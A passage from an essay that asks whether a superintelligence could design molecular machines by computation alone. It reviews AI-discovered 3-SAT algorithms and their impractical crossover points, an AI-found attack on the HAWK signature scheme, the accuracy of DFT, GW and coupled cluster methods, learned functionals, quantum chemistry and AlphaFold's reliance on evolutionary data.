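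The order of the additions can greatly affect how many steps the sum takes. Suppose the variables are in a row and each clause links three neighbours. A computer can work along the row and keep only four running totals, one for each combination of values of the last two variables. With 100 variables, this takes about a thousand steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But in a hard formula the clauses link variables from all over the row, and no order keeps the number of running totals small.

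Anthropic's algorithm replaces the tangled network with a sum of simpler ones. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm first packs the problem into *K* large tables. Each pair of tables shares a string of bits, and the two tables must agree on those bits. The algorithm rewrites these conditions as an exact sum of terms, some with minus signs, each of which can be added up quickly in the right order. It then merges the tables into groups and does the same with the groups.

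Each level of this procedure squares the number of tables and divides the exponent, measured per shared bit, by √2. Starting from four tables, four levels produce about four billion tables and cut the exponent to 1/4 of its original value. Ten levels cut it to 1/32 but require 2²⁰⁴⁸ tables. The exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log *K*, which produces the √log *n* in the running time. The log log *n* comes from an earlier step that splits formulas with many clauses into sparser ones.

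### Why nobody can use it

The crossover point is the input size above which an algorithm with better scaling takes fewer steps than the older one. If the older algorithm takes *n*³ steps and the newer one takes 1,000*n*², the crossover point is *n* = 1,000.

Even if the hidden constant were 1, the new 3-SAT algorithms would need a large number of variables before they began to beat trying all 2ⁿ choices. With logarithms to base 2, log log *n* / √log *n* equals 1 at 65,536 variables, so the algorithms would save nothing there. At a million variables, they would reduce the exponent by about 3%. Halving the exponent would take 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷.

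The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated these crossover points, leaving out smaller terms that could push them higher:

| Algorithm | Formulas | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many clauses as variables | 2⁴²⁰ clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables |
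| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables |
| OpenAI's | As many clauses as variables | 2 to the power of 44 billion clauses |

Even the smallest of these, 2⁴²⁰, is about 10¹²⁶. Nobody could write down a formula that long, and the number of steps needed to solve it would have more than 10¹²⁰ digits.

Other calculations give different figures because they measure different things. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every choice on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) calculates when the running time proved for that version drops below 2ⁿ. If the number of clauses per variable is bounded, this requires the total number of variables and clauses to exceed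 2 to the power of a billion.

Majdoddin's paper, written with the help of Claude models and dated four days after OpenAI's announcement, lowered a crossover point from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ to 2⁴²⁰. But Majdoddin also found a limit that would keep algorithms of this type, which arrange their tables in grids, from reaching useful sizes on general 3-SAT. Their exponent per shared bit is always at least 1/log₂ *K*, compared with 1 for trying every combination. To beat the best older algorithms there, the exponent has to drop to around one ten-thousandth, so *K* must have thousands of binary digits. Majdoddin concludes that no such algorithm can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however good its constants.

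This limit doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm because it is of a different type. But its constants are so large that its crossover point stays near 2 to the power of 370,000, even with improvements that Majdoddin considers justified but did not prove. An entirely new method might do far better, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

### Which hardness results survive

The new algorithms are consistent with an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that, when clauses can be any length, no algorithm can solve every formula of length *L* in 2 to the power of *L*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms divide the exponent by about √log *n*, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, so they don't save enough steps to refute SH.

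Brunner and colleagues (the MIT Hardness Group) showed that most results based on ETH still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for finding the shortest round trip through *n* points on a flat map, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, and SH still rules out an exponent of *n*⁰·⁴⁹. At 10,000 points, √*n* is 100 and *n*⁰·⁴⁹ is about 91, so the problem looks nearly as hard as before.

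SH doesn't support some of the finer distinctions that ETH did. For one problem, ETH had required a running time of about 2 to the power of *k* log *k*, but SH can't rule out 2ᵏ. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) describes algorithms that also refute other assumptions, including two about finding cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. SH is unproved, and Brunner and colleagues have already listed weaker assumptions that could replace it.

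Little has changed for a designer of physical devices. If SH is true, materials that encode large 3-SAT formulas still take more than polynomial time to analyse in the worst case. The QMA-hardness theorems are unaffected, since they only compare the difficulty of one problem with that of another.

### Faster by a fraction of a percent

Some assumptions concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and simple algorithms need about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, and the standard method needs about *n*³ steps. Researchers had long assumed that no algorithm could reduce either exponent.

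Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*. Their proof simplifies and strengthens one by an internal Anthropic model. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths.

If the hidden constants were the same as before, the new 3SUM algorithm would be less than 2% faster on a list of a billion numbers. Doubling the speed would take a list of 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, or a network of 2²⁰⁰⁰ points for the new shortest-paths algorithm. These results matter because they show that the old exponents were not the limit. Someone may now find a much better algorithm, but the new ones do not yet save noticeable time.

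### The attack on HAWK

An AI discovery in cryptography had a much greater practical effect. HAWK, which nobody had deployed yet, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding a serious flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

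Halving a key's strength cuts the work of an attack by far more than half, because strength is measured in bits and each bit doubles the work. For example, an attack on a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Ten thousand computers that each do a billion steps per second would need about 10¹⁸ years to finish it. The same computers would need three weeks for a 64-bit key.

The attack on HAWK and the refutation of ETH both reduce an exponent, but the attack does so at key sizes that people planned to use. It also exploits a weakness in one scheme, whereas an algorithm for 3-SAT must work on every formula. A designer of molecular machines likewise needs a method only for the machine she wants to build. The attack on HAWK is a reason not to assume that no such method exists just because experts haven't found one.

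Still, one broken scheme doesn't show that most hard problems have a shortcut. Anthropic has also published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points used in many codes meant to resist quantum computers. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) stresses that better long-run scaling doesn't mean anyone can break those codes in practice.

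Mathematics and cryptography also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check the results. Lean can verify a proof, and a researcher can try an attack on a small test key. If an AI invents a faster approximation for chemistry, a computer can measure its speed, but checking its accuracy requires measurements or a slower calculation that people already trust.

### What P = NP would give a designer

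The refutation of ETH leaves open whether P equals NP. The new algorithms are nowhere near polynomial. For a million variables, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs about 2⁶⁰ steps, while the new ones would need about 2 to the power of 970,000, even with a hidden constant of 1.

If someone proved P = NP with an algorithm that was fast in practice, the designer could solve any inverse problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. Given a fast program that predicts whether a protein does a certain job, she could find a protein of a given length that the program predicts will work, or learn that there is none, even with 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. She could also find the shortest fast program that reproduces a set of measurements, a practical relative of Solomonoff induction.

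A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would not necessarily help write a program that predicts what a protein does. Simulating a quantum system may be outside NP, and nobody knows whether P = NP would make it easy for an ordinary computer. The algorithm also would not supply missing measurements or determine which of two theories is right if both fit all the available data.

Perfect search can make a prediction program's errors more troublesome. Suppose that one design in 10¹² works, and that the program correctly approves it but also wrongly approves one in a million of the others. Out of 10¹² designs, it approves one that works and about a million that don't. An algorithm that returns any approved design then has about a one-in-a-million chance of returning the right one. If the program wrongly approved only one bad design in 10¹⁵, the chance would be about 99.9%. The designer would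 gain far more from a more accurate program than from a faster search.

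## Computing the properties of molecules and materials

A program's accuracy in predicting a molecule's behavior depends mostly on how it handles the repulsion between electrons. The computation needed for an exact treatment grows exponentially with the number of electrons, a problem Walter Kohn called the "exponential wall". Chemists therefore rely on approximations, chiefly density functional theory, the GW method and coupled cluster theory.

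### Three ways around the exact equation

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that have the same total density but don't repel one another directly. Each imaginary electron moves in a field that depends on the density, so a program can treat them one at a time. The program starts with a guessed density, calculates the field, works out how each electron would be spread out in that field, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats these steps with the new density until the density stops changing.

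The result would be exact if the program used the exact exchange-correlation term, which accounts for the ways electrons avoid one another. Computing that term for every system is QMA-hard, as Schuch and Verstraete showed, so chemists approximate it. The simplest approximation, called LDA, treats the electrons near each point as a uniform gas of the same density. Better ones also use how quickly the density changes from place to place. Hybrid functionals, which take more computation, add some of the exchange energy that a Hartree–Fock calculation would give. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that chemists have hundreds of approximations to choose from and often need experimental results to guide the choice.

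The GW method calculates the energy needed to add an electron to a material or remove one, which gives the band gap. An added electron pushes other electrons away, which weakens its effect at a distance. *G* describes how the added electron moves, and *W* is the weakened repulsion. The calculation starts from the result of a faster method, and the quickest version of GW depends heavily on which method is used. Li, Hillenbrand and colleagues compared two starting points for ten simple solids in *Resolving Finite-Size Errors in EOM-CCSD Band Gaps of Solids* (2026). The predicted gaps differed by 1.75 to 3.67 electronvolts. For silicon, the difference was larger than the band gap itself.

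Coupled cluster theory starts from the Hartree–Fock solution and corrects it for how electrons avoid each other in pairs and in groups of three. The CCSD(T) version, which treats the groups of three approximately, is the usual standard of accuracy for small molecules. It is less accurate for strongly correlated electrons, because the Hartree–Fock solution is then a poor starting point.

| Method | Growth in cost with the number of electrons | Cost of ten times as many electrons |
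|---|---|---|
| DFT with simple functionals | *N*³ | 1,000 times higher |
| DFT with hybrid functionals, GW | *N*⁴ | 10,000 times higher |
| CCSD(T) | *N*⁷ | 10 million times higher |

These running times are for standard programs, and clever programming can reduce them. Electrons far apart in a large molecule barely affect each other, so a program can skip most of the distant pairs. In 2013, chemists used this shortcut to apply a coupled cluster method to crambin, a protein of 644 atoms. The calculation would have been infeasible if its running time had grown as *N*⁷.

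### What one kilocalorie does to a reaction

Chemists call a calculation chemically accurate if its error is below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 electronvolts per molecule. This target matters because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the height of its energy barrier, *E*. The speed is proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is the gas constant. At 25 °C, *RT* is 0.593 kilocalories per mole. If the calculated barrier is 1 kilocalorie per mole too high, the predicted speed is too low by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4. An error of 2 kilocalories per mole gives a factor of 29, and an error of 5 gives about 4,600.

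Luise and colleagues report the average errors of several functionals on a standard set of reaction barriers. The last column converts each error into an error in speed at 25 °C:

| Functional | Type | Average error in the barrier (kcal/mol) | Error in the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | Simple | 7.84 | 560,000 times |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 5.10 | 5,500 times |
| Skala | Learned by a neural network | 1.75 | 19 times |
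| M06-2X | Hybrid | 1.22 | 8 times |

None of these functionals reaches chemical accuracy for barriers, but the best come close. The errors can also partly cancel when a designer compares two similar reactions. In the earlier example, the designer chose a reaction whose barrier was 0.5 electronvolts (11.5 kilocalories per mole) lower than any competitor's. That margin is several times the average error of the better functionals, so she could probably rely on them, at least for the kinds of reaction on which chemists have tested them.

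Calculations for industrial catalysts must be more accurate. Predicted rates of ammonia synthesis can differ by up to a factor of 100 depending on the functional, according to *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

### titotal's band gap example

titotal illustrates the cost of accuracy with the band gap. Suppose a computer with 128 processor cores needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons. If LDA grows as *N*³ and GW as *N*⁴, and the two are otherwise equally fast, the times are:

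| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 16 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

The molecular machine, with its few thousand atoms, would have at least as many electrons as the last row.

titotal then shows how little accuracy the extra time buys, using results published in 2006. LDA often got the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A careful version of GW did much better, but it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Diamond is a telling case because its crystal repeats every two atoms, so a program has to deal with only eight outer electrons at a time. The error came from the approximation itself, and a faster computer running the same method would have given the same wrong answer.

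Better methods have since become practical. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of GW on materials with measured gaps. The most accurate had an average error of about 0.3 electronvolts. It gave diamond a gap of 5.64 electronvolts against a measured 5.5, an error of only 2.5%, because two mistakes largely cancelled. The calculation ignored the vibrations of the atoms, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 electronvolts, and another approximation made the gap too small by nearly as much. The study took several million hours of processor time, even though the team ran the three most demanding versions only on crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit.

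Li and colleagues calculated band gaps with a coupled cluster method and compared them with measured values corrected to remove the effect of vibrations. For diamond they calculated 5.74 electronvolts, compared with a measured 5.80, an error of 1%. For zinc oxide they calculated 4.54, compared with a measured 3.52, an error of 29%. Their average error over ten solids was 0.32 electronvolts. The diamond result is less certain than the 1% error makes it look, because a second way of extrapolating from small samples to an infinite crystal gave 5.59.

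titotal's claim that no practical method guarantees 1% accuracy for an arbitrary material therefore still holds. But 1% is a severe test, because many of the measurements aren't that reliable either. For beryllium selenide, the benchmark listed a gap of 5.5 electronvolts, while Großmann and colleagues calculated 3.98. A later X-ray experiment had found 3.8, give or take 0.2, and the older experiment had apparently measured a different transition. In cases like this, calculation is already good enough to correct experimenters.

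### More accuracy for the same money

Researchers have also found ways to get decent accuracy with much less computation. Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa (2026), in *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost*, add one step to a fast DFT calculation, which typically makes it take 20–40% longer. The step estimates how much exchange energy the DFT functional has missed and how much the other electrons weaken it. On 454 solids, it reduced the average error from 0.71 to 0.44 electronvolts. On the smaller sets that have results from the best GW methods, its error was 0.42 electronvolts, compared with 0.25 to 0.31 for those methods. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) instead trains neural networks to predict the error of a fast calculation. The corrected band gaps have an error about 1.5 times that of a method that takes a thousand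 times as much computation.

Such corrections can fail badly when the quick calculation gets the basic character of a material wrong. One functional that Nagai and colleagues tried gives copper indium selenide, a solar cell material, almost no band gap. Their correction therefore treats the material as nearly a metal and produces a gap of 0.02 electronvolts, while the measured value is 1.04. They got 0.78 with a functional they had designed to avoid this problem.

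A faster method can improve accuracy by making it practical to account for the motion of atoms. In halide perovskites, another family of solar cell materials, the atoms move a great deal at room temperature. Nagai and colleagues found that treating the crystals as rigid and perfectly regular made the gaps 0.5 to 1.1 electronvolts too small. Their method was fast enough to apply to many snapshots of the moving atoms, which made it more useful than an exact solution for the motionless crystal would have been. The averages for 11 compositions differed from experiment by only 0.05 electronvolts, although the procedure's uncertainty is larger than that.

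Errors in computed band gaps are therefore weaker evidence against one-shot design than they first appear. Few designs fail because a gap is off by 5%, and a designer who needs a precise value can usually measure it once she has a sample. The errors are better evidence that a method can be very good on average and still fail on a particular material without warning.

### Functionals learned from data

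Microsoft's Skala is a neural network that calculates the exchange-correlation energy. Older functionals become more accurate by using inputs that take more computation, whereas Skala uses inputs that are quick to compute and learns how the electrons at one place affect those at another. Its training set contains about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from coupled cluster calculations.

On a broad benchmark of chemistry without transition metals, Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid functional that Luise and colleagues tested. Skala is also more accurate than a simple functional, and on graphics processors it takes at most 30% longer than a comparable one, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala.

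Skala is less accurate for kinds of molecules that were missing from its training data. Luise and colleagues tested it on the energy needed to break 200 small molecules into atoms. The average error was 0.92 kilocalories per mole for the 183 molecules whose electronic structure resembled that of the training data. The average for all 200 was 1.23, which implies about 4.6 for the other 17, whose electrons are more strongly correlated. The error was 12.7 on a set of problems chosen to expose a flaw in approximate functionals, which let an electron repel itself.

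Crystals are a harder test for Skala, which was trained only on atoms and molecules. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* that Skala predicted the band gaps of 15 solids with an average error of 0.43 electronvolts. That is about as good as a popular hybrid and far better than LDA's 1.41. But it placed the atoms too close together in all ten crystals whose size they calculated, by nearly 2% on average, an error that checking the band gaps alone would not have revealed.

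An earlier learned functional, Google DeepMind's DM21, also did well on molecular benchmarks. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026) notes that its calculations sometimes have trouble converging on an answer for transition metals. Abdallah and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by building more known physics into their functional and training it on metals as well as molecules. They tested it on carbon monoxide attached to platinum. Standard functionals predict that the molecule sits in a hollow between platinum atoms, but in experiments it sits on top of one. The new functional predicted the correct position even when the researchers had removed all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set.

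Anyone who invents a better approximation still has to check it, but for the chemistry of light elements such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, they can do so without new experiments. Skala's developers improved their functional by checking it against calculations that take more computing power, which chemists trust because they agree with decades of measurements. Such checks are harder for strongly correlated molecules, including many with transition metals. Luise and colleagues write that producing accurate training data for these systems on a large scale will require scientific and computational advances. A designer who can choose materials therefore has good reason to build from light elements, though even their electrons may become strongly correlated while a bond is forming or breaking.

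### Faster simulations of moving atoms

Simulating a machine requires simulating its motion, so a program must recalculate the forces on the atoms about once per femtosecond. A nanosecond takes a million steps, which must be computed one after another. At one minute per step, titotal's figure for a small DFT calculation, simulating a nanosecond would take almost two years.

An interatomic potential calculates the forces on atoms directly from their positions, without modelling the electrons. Neural networks can learn such potentials from DFT results. In 2025, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a dataset of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion hours of processor time. Meta then released UMA, a family of potentials trained on around half a billion structures of molecules, crystals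 and surfaces. OMol25's developers say such potentials can be 10,000 times faster than DFT.

At that speed, the nanosecond would take 100 minutes. But the protein kinesin takes about five milliseconds per step. Even if it had only as many electrons as titotal's small example, simulating one step would take about 950 years. Designers would need a coarser model or some way to skip the long waits between important events.

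A learned potential is faster than DFT but no more accurate, because it learns the errors of the functional used to generate its training data. It can also add new errors where the data are thin. In 2024, Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three general-purpose potentials, trained mainly on crystals near equilibrium, systematically underestimated the forces on atoms pushed far from their resting positions. Additional training on a small number of new DFT calculations removed much of the error, so this weakness is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. An AI could run those calculations without a laboratory, if DFT was accurate enough for the case.

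### Neural networks as wavefunctions

A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. Google DeepMind's FermiNet, published in 2020, takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the wavefunction's value. It replaces the impossibly large table of numbers described earlier with a formula that has a manageable number of adjustable parameters.

FermiNet needs no training data because of the variational principle, a theorem that the average energy of any trial wavefunction is at least as high as the true ground-state energy. The program samples arrangements of the electrons, estimates the energy and adjusts the network to lower it. No experiment is needed to tell which of two networks is more accurate, because if one gives a lower energy by more than the statistical error, its energy is closer to the true value.

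This is probably the best tool for an AI that wants to check its own chemistry without a laboratory. It can be extremely accurate, even for some molecules on which coupled cluster theory fails, but it is slow. The largest molecule in the original FermiNet paper had 30 electrons, and the program had to start again for each new molecule. Later programs have gone further. Microsoft's Orbformer first learns from about 22,000 structures, some with partly broken bonds, and then needs less computation for each new one. Molecules with thousands of atoms are still far too large for these networks, so they are mainly useful for studying a small part of a machine, such as the site where it forms a bond.

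The variational principle also doesn't give the size of the remaining error in a computed energy. Chemists usually want the difference between two energies, such as those at the bottom and top of a barrier. If the network is more accurate for one than the other, the difference can be wrong even though both energies are close to their true values.

### GNoME and the usefulness of predicted materials

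Predictions that take little compute allow researchers to search through far more candidates than they could make. titotal describes how materials scientists do this in stages. A rough calculation might remove 90% of the candidates, a better one 90% of the rest, and so on, until only a few are left to make. Three such stages would cut 10,000 candidates to ten. The early calculations don't have to be very accurate, as long as they rarely eliminate the best candidates.

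Google DeepMind's GNoME is the best-known search of this kind. A neural network predicted which new crystals would be stable, DFT calculations checked the predictions, and the network was then retrained on the results. In 2023, DeepMind announced 2.2 million new structures and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no known combination of competing compounds has a lower calculated energy. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals, which is good evidence that the method can find real ones.

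The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials. Thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical use unlikely. GNoME also gave every atom a fixed place in the crystal, whereas in many real crystals similar elements swap places at random. A separate dispute began when the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of predicted compounds.

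I find the critics' arguments about usefulness persuasive, but GNoME predicted only whether crystals would be stable. It made one stage of the search much faster and did not determine whether anyone could make the crystals or whether they were worth making.

The same gap exists for molecules. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) writes that the top-scoring molecules designed by AI often underperform when chemists make them, and that some take months or years to make. We should expect the top pick from many imperfect predictions to fall short of its score. If a program's errors vary as widely as the real differences between the candidates, and both follow a bell curve, the top candidate will on average be only half as far above the average candidate as its score suggests. A superintelligence could correct for this by lowering its expectations,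 but it still would not know which of the top candidates was best.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could in principle calculate a ground-state energy without approximating the repulsion between electrons. The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and one carbon atom. Bacteria use it to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Its metal atoms have many strongly correlated electrons, so simple functionals and coupled cluster theory are unreliable for it.

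In 2021, researchers at Google and elsewhere estimated that finding the energy of a simplified model of FeMoco would take about four million physical qubits and just under four days. In 2025, the company Alice & Bob put the figure at about 100,000 qubits of a special type it is developing, with a similar running time. Nobody has built either machine, and each estimate is for a single energy. Chemists would need many of these to work out how the reaction happens.

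Simulating FeMoco may not require a quantum computer. In January 2026, the chemist Garnet Chan and colleagues reported that they had calculated the ground-state energy of its standard model to chemical accuracy on ordinary computers.

Chan also co-wrote *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A quantum computer needs a good guess at a molecule's ground state to find its energy quickly, so Lee and colleagues asked whether ordinary computers can also handle the molecules for which chemists can make a good guess. In clusters of iron and sulfur, the simplest guesses became worse roughly exponentially as the number of metal atoms grew. Better guesses were possible, but the knowledge needed to make them also helped ordinary methods. In the cases they studied, the computation ordinary methods needed seemed to grow only polynomially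 with the size of the molecule. They concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential quantum advantage for typical ground states, though they did not rule one out.

A quantum advantage that is less than exponential could still be useful. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) distinguishes exponential advantages from polynomial and constant ones, and points out that chemists care about molecules of limited size and answers of limited precision. Suppose an ordinary method takes *N*⁷ steps for a molecule with *N* electrons and a quantum method takes *N*⁵, but each quantum step takes a million times longer. The quantum computer would then be faster only for molecules with more than 1,000 electrons. These numbers are invented, but real quantum computers also have to use much of their capacity to correct errors.

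An AI without a quantum computer may be at little disadvantage in calculating ground states, because ordinary computers already handle many typical molecules well. The same isn't true of predicting how a system changes over time. The result for ground states only partly helps critics of one-shot design, since it rests on how much ordinary computers can already do.

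## Proteins as a test case

Protein folding once looked hopeless to compute, but it now has a fast and accurate approximate solution. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts most of these shapes within minutes. Yudkowsky and his critics draw opposite lessons from this success.

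### Levinthal's count

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes, which is equivalent to ten settings for each of its 300 rotations. Yet proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that they could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time. In a smaller example from Karplus (1997), a chain of 100 amino acids has 10⁷⁰ possible shapes, and trying them all at 10⁻¹¹ seconds each would take about 10⁵² years.

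Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. Nearby parts of the chain quickly form small stable pieces, which guide the rest of the folding. Suppose someone wants 100 dice to all show a six. She needs about 10⁷⁸ throws if she rethrows all 100 after each failure, but only about 29 if she sets aside each six as it appears. Levinthal's figure is therefore the work required by the crudest method, like the 10⁸⁴ numbers in the wavefunction table for salt, and better methods can require far less.

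Simulating the guided process still seemed to require enormous computing power. In 1999 IBM began a $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a supercomputer for simulating how proteins fold (Crease 2003, *IBM gears up to gene challenge*). It was to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. According to Computerworld, its first folding calculation would take a year, compared with 1,000 years on the supercomputers of the day. Even programs that took shortcuts needed a lot of computing. One structure prediction used more than 40,000 processors for almost three hours (Mueller 2006). Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, writes that researchers gradually came to believe physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

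### How AlphaFold 2 avoided the simulation

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. It first searches databases of natural proteins for relatives of that protein (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). When a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge makes the two repel each other. A second mutation that reverses the other charge restores the attraction. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the fold.

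The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. It repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also compares the pairs in groups of three, because if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A second part of the network turns the tables into a shape, starting with every amino acid at the same point and moving them apart step by step. The program then feeds the result back into the network several times to refine it.

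DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The team then used the trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate. Computation can therefore supply some of the training data, once there are enough measurements to train a first network.

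A prediction for a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor. Training a network took 128 processor cores about 11 days. Even at the chips' top speed, training would have taken about 7 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of what IBM's planned machine would have done in its year-long calculation.

### Results since 2020

In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

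By the 2024 contest, structure predictions for single proteins had little room left for improvement. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them agree with experiment about as closely as measurement uncertainty allows. For every target, at least one team found the right overall fold, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Large proteins were harder to predict. The best prediction scored below 90 out of 100 for 21 targets, and 18 of these were from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

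The structures of protein complexes, groups of proteins that bind together, are harder still to predict. Predictions of which parts touch improved greatly in 2022 but only slightly in 2024, when the average score was about 0.8 out of 1. The best team still did poorly on three of eight complexes involving antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to foreign molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was slightly better at complexes than AlphaFold 2. But in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) found that this advantage disappeared when teams ran AlphaFold 2 a very large number of times and chose among the results.

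The organisers of the 2026 contest wrote that the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau", and they chose harder targets (CASP (2026)). 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported on November 30, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins. The team's program gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs and picks the best result, so the leading method still relies heavily on the results of past evolution.

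### Cleverness or data

AlphaFold 2 can be read as proof that a clever approximation may solve a supposedly intractable problem, and there is good evidence for this reading. Most of the data were public, so the other teams in 2020 could use them too, but their errors were about three times as large or more. DeepMind's own first version had a median error of 6.6 ångströms in 2018, and the public data did not change nearly enough in two years to explain the improvement.

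AlphaFold 2's success can also be read as a result of decades of experiments. Even at a month per protein, one laboratory would have needed over 8,000 years to measure the roughly 100,000 different proteins in the archive. AlphaFold 2 also becomes much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues reran it on the proteins from the 2020 contest without two large sequence databases, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins were barely affected, but a few lost more than 20 points.

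RNA, a molecule related to DNA, folds into complicated shapes as proteins do. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that neural networks were no better than older methods at predicting its structure, and that both did very badly when nobody had measured a similar molecule. They suspect the main reason is that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are known, though RNA may also be harder to predict in itself.

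More capable AI has not removed the need for data either. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write their own code. The agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

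These results are consistent with each other if AlphaFold 2 needed both the archive and a much better way of using it. A superintelligence might likewise learn far more from existing measurements than people do, but only where they exist.

*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* adds that evolution had selected the easy cases. Natural proteins belong to a few thousand families of folds, a tiny and orderly part of all possible sequences, and the post compares the trained network to a huge set of stored hints about that part. It concludes that such a program is guaranteed to fail on other sequences. That conclusion is too strong, because the NP-hardness of folding on a grid concerns only the worst cases. Levinthal also doubted that a random chain of 150 amino acids would settle into a unique shape, and a designer loses little if her program fails on chains that have no unique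 shape to predict.

### Switching, mutations and binding

Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler, who could predict the planets' orbits but did not know the principles behind them, which Newton later found. Such a program may do well on familiar cases and fail when something changes. A molecular machine has to change shape and grip other molecules, so these failures matter more to its designer than the error in a single static structure.

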